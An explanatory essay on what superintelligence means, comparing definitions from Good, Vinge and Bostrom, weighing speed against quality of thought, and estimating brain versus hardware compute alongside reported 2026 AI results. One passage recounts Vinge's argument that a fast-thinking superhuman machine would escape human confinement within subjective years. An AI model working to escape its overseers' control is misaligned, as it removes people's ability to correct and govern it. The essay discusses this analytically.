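# Superintelligence: what smarter-than-human AI means, and whether speed or self-improvement could produce it

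## What does superintelligence mean?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The word usually refers to artificial intelligence (AI), but AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* points out that a human with enough technological enhancement could also qualify. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about the idea since the 1960s, largely because of the consequences they expected. A machine that was better than people at science and engineering would presumably also be better at building machines.

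The literature on superintelligence repeatedly discusses two routes to it. One is speed, which means building something that works like a human brain and running it much faster than a brain can. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps to build a more capable AI, which is then better at building the next. Whether either route would lead to superintelligence depends partly on how the term is defined, and the main definitions differ.

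### The definitions

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any person, however clever (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Read literally, this requires the machine to beat the best chess player at chess, the best composer at composing and the best diplomat at diplomacy, and no human comes close to doing all of that. Designing machines is also an intellectual activity, and Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" starts from this point.

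Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, set a less demanding standard. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, refers to "entities with greater than human intelligence" without specifying which tasks they must do better or by how much. He gave four ways such an entity might come about: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, an interface so close that the person using it counts as superhumanly intelligent, or a biological improvement to the human brain. He also distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind that merely runs fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks better.

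The Singularity Institute, a research non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred the phrase "smarter-than-human intelligence". Its introductory text *What is the Singularity?* (2010) sets the threshold at a single mind "significantly beyond the humanly possible level". It does not explain what "smarter" consists of, on the grounds that people who try to describe a better-than-human guesser are themselves guessing with human brains. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, has used the looser description "something far more capable than a human".

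The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two definitions of superintelligence. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those areas. Bostrom allowed any kind of hardware and left open whether the intellect would be conscious. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Most people now quote the 2014 version, but it is vaguer on an important point, because "humans" could mean typical people or the best ones.

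The same book distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take. Reference entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site, give them as follows:

- A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to the EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Across many very general domains, in the words of the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, its performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".
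- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, as the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* has it, "qualitatively much more intelligent".

*Superintelligence 5*, a summary written for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares intelligence with baking. A baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes, which correspond to speed, collective, and quality superintelligence. A collective superintelligence does well on jobs that can be split into parts, while a quality superintelligence could do things that no human can do in practice, much as humans do things that no other animal can. Bostrom thinks any one of the three could eventually build the other two, so in the long run they could all achieve the same things.

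### Where the definitions differ

| Definition | Which tasks | Better than whom | By how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | all | any person, however clever | "far" |
| Vinge, 1993 | not stated | humans | any amount |
| *What is the Singularity?* | not stated | the human maximum | "significantly" |
| Bostrom, 1998 | practically every field | the best human brains | "much" |
| Bostrom, 2014 | virtually all domains | humans | "greatly" |
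| Bostrom, 2014, collective form | many very general domains | any current cognitive system | "vastly" |

People most often skip the "better than whom" column. A machine could be smarter than every individual scientist and still achieve less than the scientific community, which has millions of specialists and several centuries of notes. Only the definition of the collective form requires outperforming the whole community. This is arguably the right comparison for self-improvement, since an AI that designs AI competes with the whole research field and its accumulated methods.

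The required margin over humans matters less often, but it excludes some odd cases. A mind one per cent better than the best human at everything would meet Vinge's definition but not Good's or Bostrom's.

A chess engine is the simplest of the hard cases. It beats every human at chess by a wide margin but can do nothing else, so Good's "all" and Bostrom's "virtually all" exclude it. Vinge's and the Singularity Institute's definitions exclude it only if "intelligence" means something general, which both seem to have assumed.

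A large company is harder to classify, because an aircraft manufacturer can design an airliner and no individual can. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, arguing that they are not intellects and that they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. *Superintelligence 5* gives another example of this weakness. If a thief takes chewing gum from a Target store, an employee can step in, but no faster than any other person would, and the company does no extra thinking at that moment. Whatever intelligence the company applied to shoplifting went into its procedures months or years earlier.

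By 2014 Bostrom had widened his definition to include groups. A present-day company still doesn't qualify, but now because it is not far enough ahead of what already exists. The change matters for AI because a developer can run thousands of copies of one system as a single organisation. A sceptic could deny that such an organisation is an intellect at all under the 1998 definition, but could dispute only how well it performs under the 2014 one.

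The last case is a system that leads the world in mathematics but lacks everyday judgement. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes it, because the definition requires general wisdom and social skills. The 2014 wording is more open to dispute, because there is no agreed list of domains. Someone who counts algebra, geometry and number theory as three domains and all of social life as one will get a different answer from someone who counts mathematics as one domain and social life as several.

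### What current AI consists of

This last case comes close to describing the AI of late 2026, but explaining why requires a few terms from biology and computing.

A neuron is a nerve cell. Bostrom put the number in a human brain at about 100 billion, each with around 5,000 synapses, the junctions across which neurons pass signals. A processor is the part of a computer that carries out instructions, in very small arithmetical and logical steps. A neural network is a program that borrows the rough layout of a brain. It has many simple units, and each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, the unit's output is

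f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ),

where f is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns every negative total into zero. The weights determine how the network behaves. Nobody writes them by hand; they come out of training.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) explains training with a puzzle in which a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solved puzzle as a sentence using 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop that means "solved". The first 16 symbols record the starting board and the rest record the moves. The network learns to guess the next symbol. After each batch of guesses, the training program compares them with the real sentences and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right symbols more likely. The guesses improve over many sentences. Because the symbols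 after the starting board record moves, a network that guesses them consistently well can solve the puzzle.

Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, are first trained the same way, but on human writing instead of puzzle solutions. When a trained model runs, its weights stay fixed. A user enters text, and the model produces its answer piece by piece. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and run many copies at once. Most models also work inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. Compute is the computing power used to train models, run them and test ideas for new ones.

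### How the AI of late 2026 compares

The strongest results are in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof are correct, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

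*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a run of AI results that came before the Riemann hypothesis was solved, starting in May with a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which, like the Riemann hypothesis, was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. In October it released hundreds of results at once. Even so, the Riemann hypothesis was solved much earlier than specialists expected. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

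Commentators disagree about how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. The summary of Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credited the model with solving the problem and reported that some people wondered whether advanced superintelligence was beginning. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof took months of extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have found it alone. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

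If Marcus is right, the result is rather good evidence for the third route on Vinge's list but poor evidence for Good's machine, because a person and a computer working closely together did what no mathematician had managed in 167 years. Vinge called this route "intelligence amplification" and thought it probably easier than pure AI. Whether such a pair counts as an entity of greater than human intelligence depends on how literally one takes Vinge's description, but the AI of 2026 comes closer to meeting this definition than any of the others.

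Results outside mathematics are harder to interpret. ARC-AGI-3, a test launched in March 2026, puts an AI system into interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal, so it must explore. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard scaffold, at a cost of $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own scaffold. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, again with a special set-up, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

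It is unclear which figure describes the intellect. Bostrom leaves open what a superintelligence is made from, so a model and its scaffold together could reasonably count as one. But the definition also requires superiority in "virtually all domains", and a scaffold that helps on one kind of test may not help on others. Bhatia wrote in September 2026 that the models "can still make basic blunders" despite their powerful abilities, a pattern that researchers call jagged intelligence.

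So the AI of late 2026 does not meet Good's definition or either of Bostrom's general ones, because it lacks the breadth they require. Whether it meets the Singularity Institute's threshold is more debatable. People could not practically produce a 17-million-line proof by hand, and Williams thinks it is probably more Lean than humans have ever written, but one proof does not show that an AI is generally smarter than humans.

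People disagree about how long the gap in breadth will last. Zvi (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the methods behind the proof should carry over to anything with a definite test of success, including improving AI. Yudkowsky adds that the Riemann hypothesis is hard to dismiss as a problem that happened to suit machines, because people had for decades named it as the warning sign to watch for. Williams takes that possibility seriously, but also considers that the ability may not generalise far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, leaving models that can solve the hardest maths problems but "struggle to plan a wedding". The disagreement seems to be mainly about how much of what people call intelligence a developer can test automatically, since a program can check a proof line by line but no comparable program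 exists for checking a wedding plan.

### Why "twice as smart" has no fixed meaning

All of these definitions rest on comparisons ("far surpass", "much smarter"), and none of them gives a unit. IQ doesn't provide one, because an IQ score is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so a score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. A score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero point on both scales is a convention. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200, so there is nobody to calibrate the top of the scale against. Existing tests reach their maximum scores before that point. Vinge guessed in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks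 on any written intelligence test.

Chess ratings look more promising, because they predict something. On the standard formula, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91. But only the difference d appears in the formula. Adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would change no prediction at all, so a ratio of two ratings means nothing even within chess.

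Test percentages do have a true zero, but they are still misleading because two scores can be compared in more than one way. Going from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 multiplies the score by 1.6, but it also shrinks the gap to a perfect score from 37.3 points to 0.1, a factor of 373. Either number could describe how much "better" the second result is, and nothing about intelligence makes one of them the right choice.

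The term "human-level" is ambiguous. *Superintelligence Reading Group*, from the same series of posts on Bostrom's book, points out that it can mean a machine that does a job as well as a person at any price, or one that does it as well for a person's wage. AI could also replace most workers by doing lower-quality work much more cheaply, and it is not clear what level that would be. The comparison with people may itself be a problem. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not think or reason as humans do, and discusses better ways to measure machine cognition. If Mitchell is right, a test designed for people may measure something else when a machine takes it.

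Speed is easier to quantify than the number or quality of minds. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner. For a person of higher quality, there is no obvious factor to multiply by. The Singularity Institute similarly observed that neurons are plainly slower than transistors, but minds are much harder to compare. It suggested that this is why discussions of superintelligence sometimes drift towards faster or bigger brains, though it thought better minds matter more.

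## Would a mind that only thinks faster be superintelligent?

Faster thinking is easy to measure, but it may not amount to greater intelligence. Vinge (1993) raised this question in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his NASA paper, while arguing that people could not safely confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being shut in their own homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time, and two of those years would last about a minute for the masters.

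Vinge called this fast-thinking prisoner "weakly superhuman". His weak and strong superhumanity correspond to weak and strong superintelligence in AI. A weak superintelligence is a mind of roughly human quality that surpasses people only because it runs faster. A strong superintelligence thinks better than any human, and no amount of extra human thinking time would match it. The speed-up factor is how many times faster than a human a mind runs. At a factor of 1,000, a mind does 1,000 days of thinking, or nearly three years, in each day.

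Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would add up to any human insight. He evidently thought not. The original paper added that a dog mind might do better if someone rewired it first, but then the improvement would come from the rewiring.

The example is convincing about dogs. It carries over to people if some possible mind could surpass humans the way humans surpass dogs, but not if humans have already passed a threshold that dogs have not.

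### The argument that speed is enough

Suppose a research field employs 1,000 people. One mind of the same quality, with a speed-up factor of 1,000, would put in as many hours of thought each year as the whole field, and it would not have to write papers to tell itself what it had found. The computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, expected ordinary hardware progress to produce such a mind within ten years of the first human-level AI, with no change to the software. Hall estimated that it could:

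- get through a typical book in a second and understand all of it;
- complete a college course, homework included, in ten minutes;
- write a well-researched book in two or three hours;
- produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

The last three figures fit a factor of 1,000, which turns two weeks into about 38 years. The first figure is too optimistic, because it implies that a person can read a book in 17 minutes. If a person takes a more typical six hours, the faster mind would take about 22 seconds. Even with that correction, it is easy to see why Hall found it hard not to consider such an intellect "strictly more powerful than human".

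History offers some support for the idea that a faster mind would be superintelligent. As *What is the Singularity?* points out, the human brain has not changed since the 15th century. People have still gone from the first printed books to computers through time and accumulated work, and a speed-up provides both. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human one would do five centuries of thinking in six months. At a million times faster, it would fit the time from Socrates to the present into less than 22 hours.

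But billions of people lived during those centuries, and new ones were always being born. A single mind might run out of new ideas. Vinge himself thought that a mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". A mind running a million times faster than a human's would experience that much time in a day or two.

Another argument, from Bostrom's mailing-list post *Genius dogs* (1997), draws on the theory of computation. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any procedure any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A person of normal intelligence can do the same with enough scrap paper and patience. So if a computer could run a better mind, a sufficiently fast person could work through its steps by hand and arrive at the same answers.

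A person could in principle reproduce the activity of a better mind step by step, but it would take extremely long. With 100 billion neurons, 5,000 synapses on each and, say, 100 signals per second at each synapse, one second of brain activity involves about 5 × 10¹⁶ events. A person who worked through one event per second would need 1.6 billion years to reproduce it, and someone thinking a million times faster would still need about 1,600 years. The person would also need a description of the better mind to work from, and would not have to understand any of the results, so it seems more accurate to call the person slow hardware for a superintelligence than a superintelligence.

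Yudkowsky (1997) wrote in *Re: Genius dogs* that a sped-up brain is superintelligent if intelligence means the number of operations per second, but not if it means "smartness".

### The argument that some ideas are out of reach

The Singularity Institute took the first of Yudkowsky's two meanings. In its introduction, it called speed "comparatively unimportant" next to better intelligence, even though it considered a million-fold speed-up physically possible. Its main evidence was the evolution of humans from earlier primates, the largest known jump in intelligence. The brain became three times larger and the prefrontal cortex, the region most associated with planning, became six times larger, but processing speed did not increase a thousand-fold.

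The institute also distinguished between speeding up a whole mind, which does not make it smarter, and giving more processing power to the processes that underlie intelligence, which might. For example, people can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, and running a person faster would not change that number. A mind that could hold a hundred facts at once might notice a pattern involving ten of them. A fast human would have to go through the facts ten at a time, and there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from a hundred. Checking one combination per subjective second, a human sped up a million times would take 200 days to go through them all.

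Any computer above a fairly low threshold of capability can run any program that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Hall asked whether learning has a similar threshold, which he called universality, at which a program can improve itself without limit. If it does, and humans are above it, then a person with enough time could learn anything that any other mind could. Strong superintelligence, as defined above, would then be impossible, and every superintelligence would be a weak one with much greater speed or more memory.

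One argument against universality comes from animals. Chimpanzees learn, but Hall thinks they would never create even a chimp-level AI, no matter how long they worked on it. Humans also learn in fixed phases, as with language in childhood, and nobody's intelligence has ever grown through runaway self-improvement. A more theoretical objection concerns inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. A learner needs some bias to get beyond small problems, but a strong bias lets it learn quickly only within a limited range. On this argument, any learner good enough to be useful will never reach some ideas.

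Hall supports universality by pointing out that people can learn to work with things they have no built-in ability to picture, such as four-dimensional objects, and get better with practice. He also compares humans with Neanderthals, who had brains about 10% larger but whose technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years. He thinks a difference that large needs a qualitative explanation, such as a general learning ability. The argument he finds most compelling is that science as a whole shows no sign of an upper bound. Individual scientists get stuck, but the community eventually replaces one framework with another, and anyone who could build one human-level machine could build a community of them.

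This last argument is good evidence that humans can go much further than any individual has gone. It is weaker evidence that there is no limit, because a community that was going to stop progressing in another thousand years would look the same today. The argument also concerns a community, and Hall accepts that one person, even with unlimited time and memory, might become too set in their ways to ever progress further. He suspects that the average human mind is just below the threshold, and wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 "would simply get a lot of work done" while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

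Robin Hanson, an economist who debated Vinge's ideas in the late 1990s, was closer to Hall's optimistic view. Vinge had compared humans trying to understand their successors to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans have a general language that someone could use to explain almost anything to them. On this view, the one big step is gaining the ability to think abstractly, which humans already have.

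The philosopher Max More drew a different lesson from the dog, arguing that a superfast human would still have a human's imagination and difficulty with long chains of reasoning. He also doubted that a faster human-level mind would succeed in building anything smarter, since the world already contained plenty of human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists had not managed to do so. This was not strong evidence even in 1998, because cognitive science was then only about four decades old, and a mind running 1,000 times faster would get through four decades of thinking in about two weeks.

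Nobody has run a human mind for a thousand years, so the question of universality remains open. It is easier to work out how much speed would help with particular kinds of problem.

### How far speed gets in a search

Many problems amount to searching through possibilities. Suppose that a door has a panel of n switches and opens only when every switch is in the right position. There are 2ⁿ settings, so each extra switch doubles the search. Someone who has time for N tries can search a panel of log₂ N switches. A speed-up factor of s multiplies the number of tries by s, and log₂(sN) = log₂ s + log₂ N, so the fast searcher can handle

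log₂ s

more switches. For s = 1,000,000, this is about 20. A person trying one setting per second could finish a 24-switch panel within a year, and a mind a million times faster could finish a 44-switch panel. A 60-switch panel would take the faster mind more than 36,000 years.

The gain is smaller still if each step has more than two options. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a million-fold speed-up lets an exhaustive search look about four moves further ahead, two for each side. The gain is larger for problems where the work grows more slowly with size. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, the same speed-up allows a problem 1,000 times larger, and if the work grows in proportion to size, a million times larger.

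A better method can matter far more than speed. If each switch on the panel clicks when it reaches the right position, anyone who notices the click can open a 60-switch door in about a minute. But speed can also help a mind find the better method. A slow-witted person who needed a month to notice the click would notice it in 2.6 seconds if they thought a million times faster. The fast mind loses only if it would never have noticed the click, so the example leads back to Hall's question.

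### Work that thinking cannot speed up

Most projects also involve things other than thought. Someone has to grow the cells, build the prototype or wait for a reply. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made a similar point about computers, and the formula that bears his name applies equally well to minds. Suppose that a project takes one unit of time, that a share p of it is thinking, and that thinking becomes s times faster. The rest still takes 1 − p, and the thinking now takes p/s, so the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

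1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of experiments and waiting, so p = 0.9. If the mind thinks 1,000 times faster (s = 1,000), the thinking takes just over three days, but the experiments and waiting still take a year, which the mind would experience as 1,000 years. The project finishes 9.9 times faster, and even infinitely fast thinking would make it only 10 times faster.

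| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

If thinking makes up 99% or less of a project, thinking 1,000 times faster brings nearly all of the possible benefit. For a project that is 90% thinking, thinking 10 times faster makes the work 5.3 times faster, and speeding up thinking by another factor of 100,000 less than doubles that gain.

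Several critics have reasoned this way. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the same reading group on Bostrom's book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress very much because slower processes would soon hold it back. More argued that a superfast mind would have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and organisations. Hanson argued that, across the economy, faster calculation lowers the cost of some kinds of production, which raises output once but does not by itself make later growth faster.

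The formula's weakness is that it holds p fixed, which assumes that a fast thinker would do the project in the same way as a slow one. People run many experiments because thinking takes them a long time. A mind that thought much faster would presumably think far more about each experiment and run fewer of them. Suppose that ten times as much thought would cut the ten-year project's experiments from a year to three months. This wouldn't be worthwhile for a human, who would need 90 years to do the thinking. A mind 1,000 times faster would do it in 33 days and finish the project in about four months, 29 times faster than the original. That speed-up is still far below 1,000, but it is well above the ceiling of 10 that Amdahl's formula gives when p is fixed.

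John Gustafson, another computer scientist, observed in 1988 that people who get a faster computer tend to give it bigger problems instead of solving the old ones sooner. A fast mind could similarly change its projects, favouring work that is nearly all thought. Pure mathematics is close to the bottom row of the table, while a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years is close to the top. AI research is somewhere in between, because researchers have to test their ideas and the tests use compute.

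So Kelly and More are right that a mind thinking a thousand times faster would not make progress a thousand times faster in general. Some fields would speed up almost as much as the thinking, while others would continue at close to their present pace.

### One fast mind or many ordinary ones

A developer with enough hardware might be able to choose between running one mind 1,000 times faster and running 1,000 copies at normal speed. Both provide the same number of hours of thought. They differ mainly in serial speed, which is how fast a mind can complete steps that must follow one another.

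Suppose that 60% of a project is thinking that a team could divide up, 30% is thinking in which each step depends on the one before, and 10% is waiting. The fast mind speeds up both kinds of thinking and finishes 9.9 times as fast. The copies speed up only the first kind, so 40% of the original time remains and they finish 2.5 times as fast. That estimate excludes the time they need to communicate. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs, and although not every pair needs to confer, each copy must spend some time finding out what the others have done.

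*Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. In principle, it can work on a thousand separate tasks by switching between them. Anyone could also have a real-time conversation with it, so Bostrom's complaint about the scientific community would not apply to it.

One possible exception discussed in the post is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches. The post's answer is that a fast mind could take different approaches at different times, but this may be harder than it sounds. Hall gives the example of Alfred Wegener, who argued for continental drift against the orthodoxy of his field. Someone who already believes that the continents are fixed may find it hard to set that belief aside at will and spend a subjective decade working from Wegener's view. Identical copies of one AI would have much the same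 problem, since they would start with the same blind spots, so this is an argument for having many different minds rather than many copies of one.

A fast mind's advantage over a large community depends partly on why large communities are inefficient. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter, Phil Goetz, reported that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousand-fold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of their colleagues' work. If he is right, a single mind that remembered all its own work would have a great advantage. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, said that each publishable experiment was far more complicated than the last. If advances have slowed mainly because the remaining discoveries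 are harder, a fast mind would run into the same difficulty sooner.

The fast mind is better for a long proof, the design of a tightly connected system or anything with a close deadline. Copies do about as well at testing a million separate candidates, and they suit jobs that happen at human pace in many places at once, such as teaching or nursing. Copies are also easier to obtain, because anyone with a model's weights can run more of them by adding machines, which does little to speed up steps that have to happen in order.

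### When speed alone would be enough

Given unlimited time, an equally good human would get as far as a weak superintelligence. But a researcher works for perhaps 40 years, so no human could solve a problem that needs 400 years of continuous thought by one mind. A mind that thinks 1,000 times faster could finish it in five months. An observer would find it hard to distinguish this mind from a strong superintelligence.

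Speed also improves the quality of answers when time is limited. In a negotiation, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a human has nearly 17 minutes to consider each second of the conversation. The other side would notice that its answers are unusually good, but not that it thinks quickly.

Speed can even supply some of the breadth that Good's and Bostrom's definitions require. Hall says people need about a decade to become really expert in a field. A mind running 1,000 times faster would need less than four days. In a year, it could train in about a hundred fields, provided that it remembered what it learned and the training did not depend on slow practice in the physical world.

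Speed alone would make a mind superintelligent if the original mind was at least as good as a capable research scientist, could learn new fields, and could keep having new ideas over thousands of subjective years. The speed-up would also have to be large, and the mind would have to be compared with individual humans working to the same deadline. To match the thinking hours of the whole scientific community, it would have to run millions of times faster. Even that would not make it greatly superior in fields where experiments take most of the time, unless it could find ways to avoid most of the experiments. A mind of ordinary ability that soon began to repeat itself would not meet any of the stricter definitions at any speed.

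## How much faster than a brain does electronic hardware run?

Estimates of how fast a machine could think often start from how fast its parts switch. *What is the Singularity?* gives the usual figures. Most human neurons can fire at most 200 times a second, while computer chips of the time ran at about 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion clock cycles a second. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that keeps the parts of a chip in step. The ratio is

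2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses the same two numbers. The Singularity Institute gave a rounder, more cautious figure of at least a million-fold speed-up. A year contains about 31.6 million seconds (365.25 × 24 × 60 × 60), so a mind running a million times faster than a human would live through a subjective year in about 31.6 seconds, which is the source of the often repeated figure of 31 seconds.

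Good (1965) compared the same two rates in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* and drew a different conclusion. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, giving them an advantage of "say a million" over the brain. (Ordinary computers reached that rate around 2000.) But he estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of synapses, all working at the same time. He thought a machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to compete, despite its faster pulses. He allowed for an exception because neurons are unreliable. The brain may therefore do much of its work several times over, and a machine with reliable parts could skip the repetition.

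### Why the ratio of clock rates overstates the speed-up

A neuron combines signals from thousands of synapses before it fires, whereas a simple arithmetic unit on a chip does roughly one multiplication or addition per cycle. The figures used earlier give about 5 × 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second for a whole brain. A single unit running at 2 GHz has a clock ten million times faster than a neuron, but if it handled one synaptic event per cycle, it would need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to get through one second of brain activity.

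Adding more units solves this problem, and people who defend the comparison generally have such hardware in mind. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that imitating one neural spike takes 1,000 sequential transistor operations. Neurons fire about 100 times a second and transistors can switch billions of times a second, so the machine would still think 10,000 times faster than a human, and a subjective year would last 53 minutes.

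Yudkowsky and Soares are estimating the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and they would be surprised if it needed to be much longer than 1,000. They are not estimating the work needed to simulate a neuron's chemistry, and they acknowledge that scientists have not agreed on how many transistors it would take to reproduce the process that determines whether a neuron fires.

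*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* also assumes about 1,000 clock cycles, but per thought instead of per spike, and estimates a million-fold speed-up. This speed-up is right only if a human takes about a second per thought. The choice of unit changes the answer by a factor of 100, and nobody knows how many spikes in a row make up a thought.

Both calculations describe hardware that nobody has built. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* examines the chips that companies actually use, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and finds that they spend much of their time waiting for data. The A100, an NVIDIA GPU from 2020, runs at up to 1.41 GHz, but fetching a number from the nearest on-chip memory takes about 30 cycles, and fetching it from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. With other delays included, multiplying even very small matrices (grids of numbers)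 takes about 4.5 microseconds. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.

Language models consist largely of such multiplications. A typical one might have 100 layers with two multiplications in each, and each has to wait for the one before:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds.

The model takes 20 milliseconds to produce one token, which is a word or part of a word. In that time the chip's clock ticks 28 million times, while a neuron can fire at most four times. Measured by the time a useful step takes, the chip's lead over the neuron is therefore far less than a factor of ten million and may not exist.

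A commenter on the post objected that this results from how people build chips. An engineer could give every connection in a network its own multiplier, and signals would then pass through the layers at close to the clock rate. The commenter estimated that this machine could run about a million times faster than the brain. But for a model with 175 billion weights, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the GPU that followed the A100, and most companies get more value from slower chips that many users can share. Another commenter doubted that signals could cross so much silicon quickly enough. The million-fold figure is probably best read as a rough guess about specialised hardware that nobody has had a reason to pay for.

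### How much computing the brain does

The brain's total output of work is a separate question from its speed. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s means such operations per second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do what a brain does:

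- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's own mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance.
- The functional method takes a part of the brain that artificial systems can already approximate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up from there.
- The limit method uses the brain's energy supply and the physical minimum energy per operation to set an upper bound.
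- The communication method starts from how much information the brain moves around.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A rough version of the calculation assumes a hundred trillion synapses, an average of one signal per second through each, and ten operations per signal, for a total of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 100 signals per second, the total would be 10¹⁷. Most of the range comes from uncertainty about inputs like the signal rate.

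Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain's performance on tasks, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. He is a philosopher, and he says that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower numbers. He estimates how much computation would be sufficient, so a more efficient program might need much less.

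In 2020 a high-end GPU performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. NVIDIA lists its current Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, and a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of them at 1.6 × 10²⁰. The table divides these figures by several possible FLOP/s values for the brain.

| FLOP/s needed to match one brain | Brains per Rubin GPU | Brains per 100-megawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 400 | 16 million |
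| 10¹⁵ | 4 | 160,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 0.04 | 1,600 |
| 10²¹ | 0.000004 | 0.16 |

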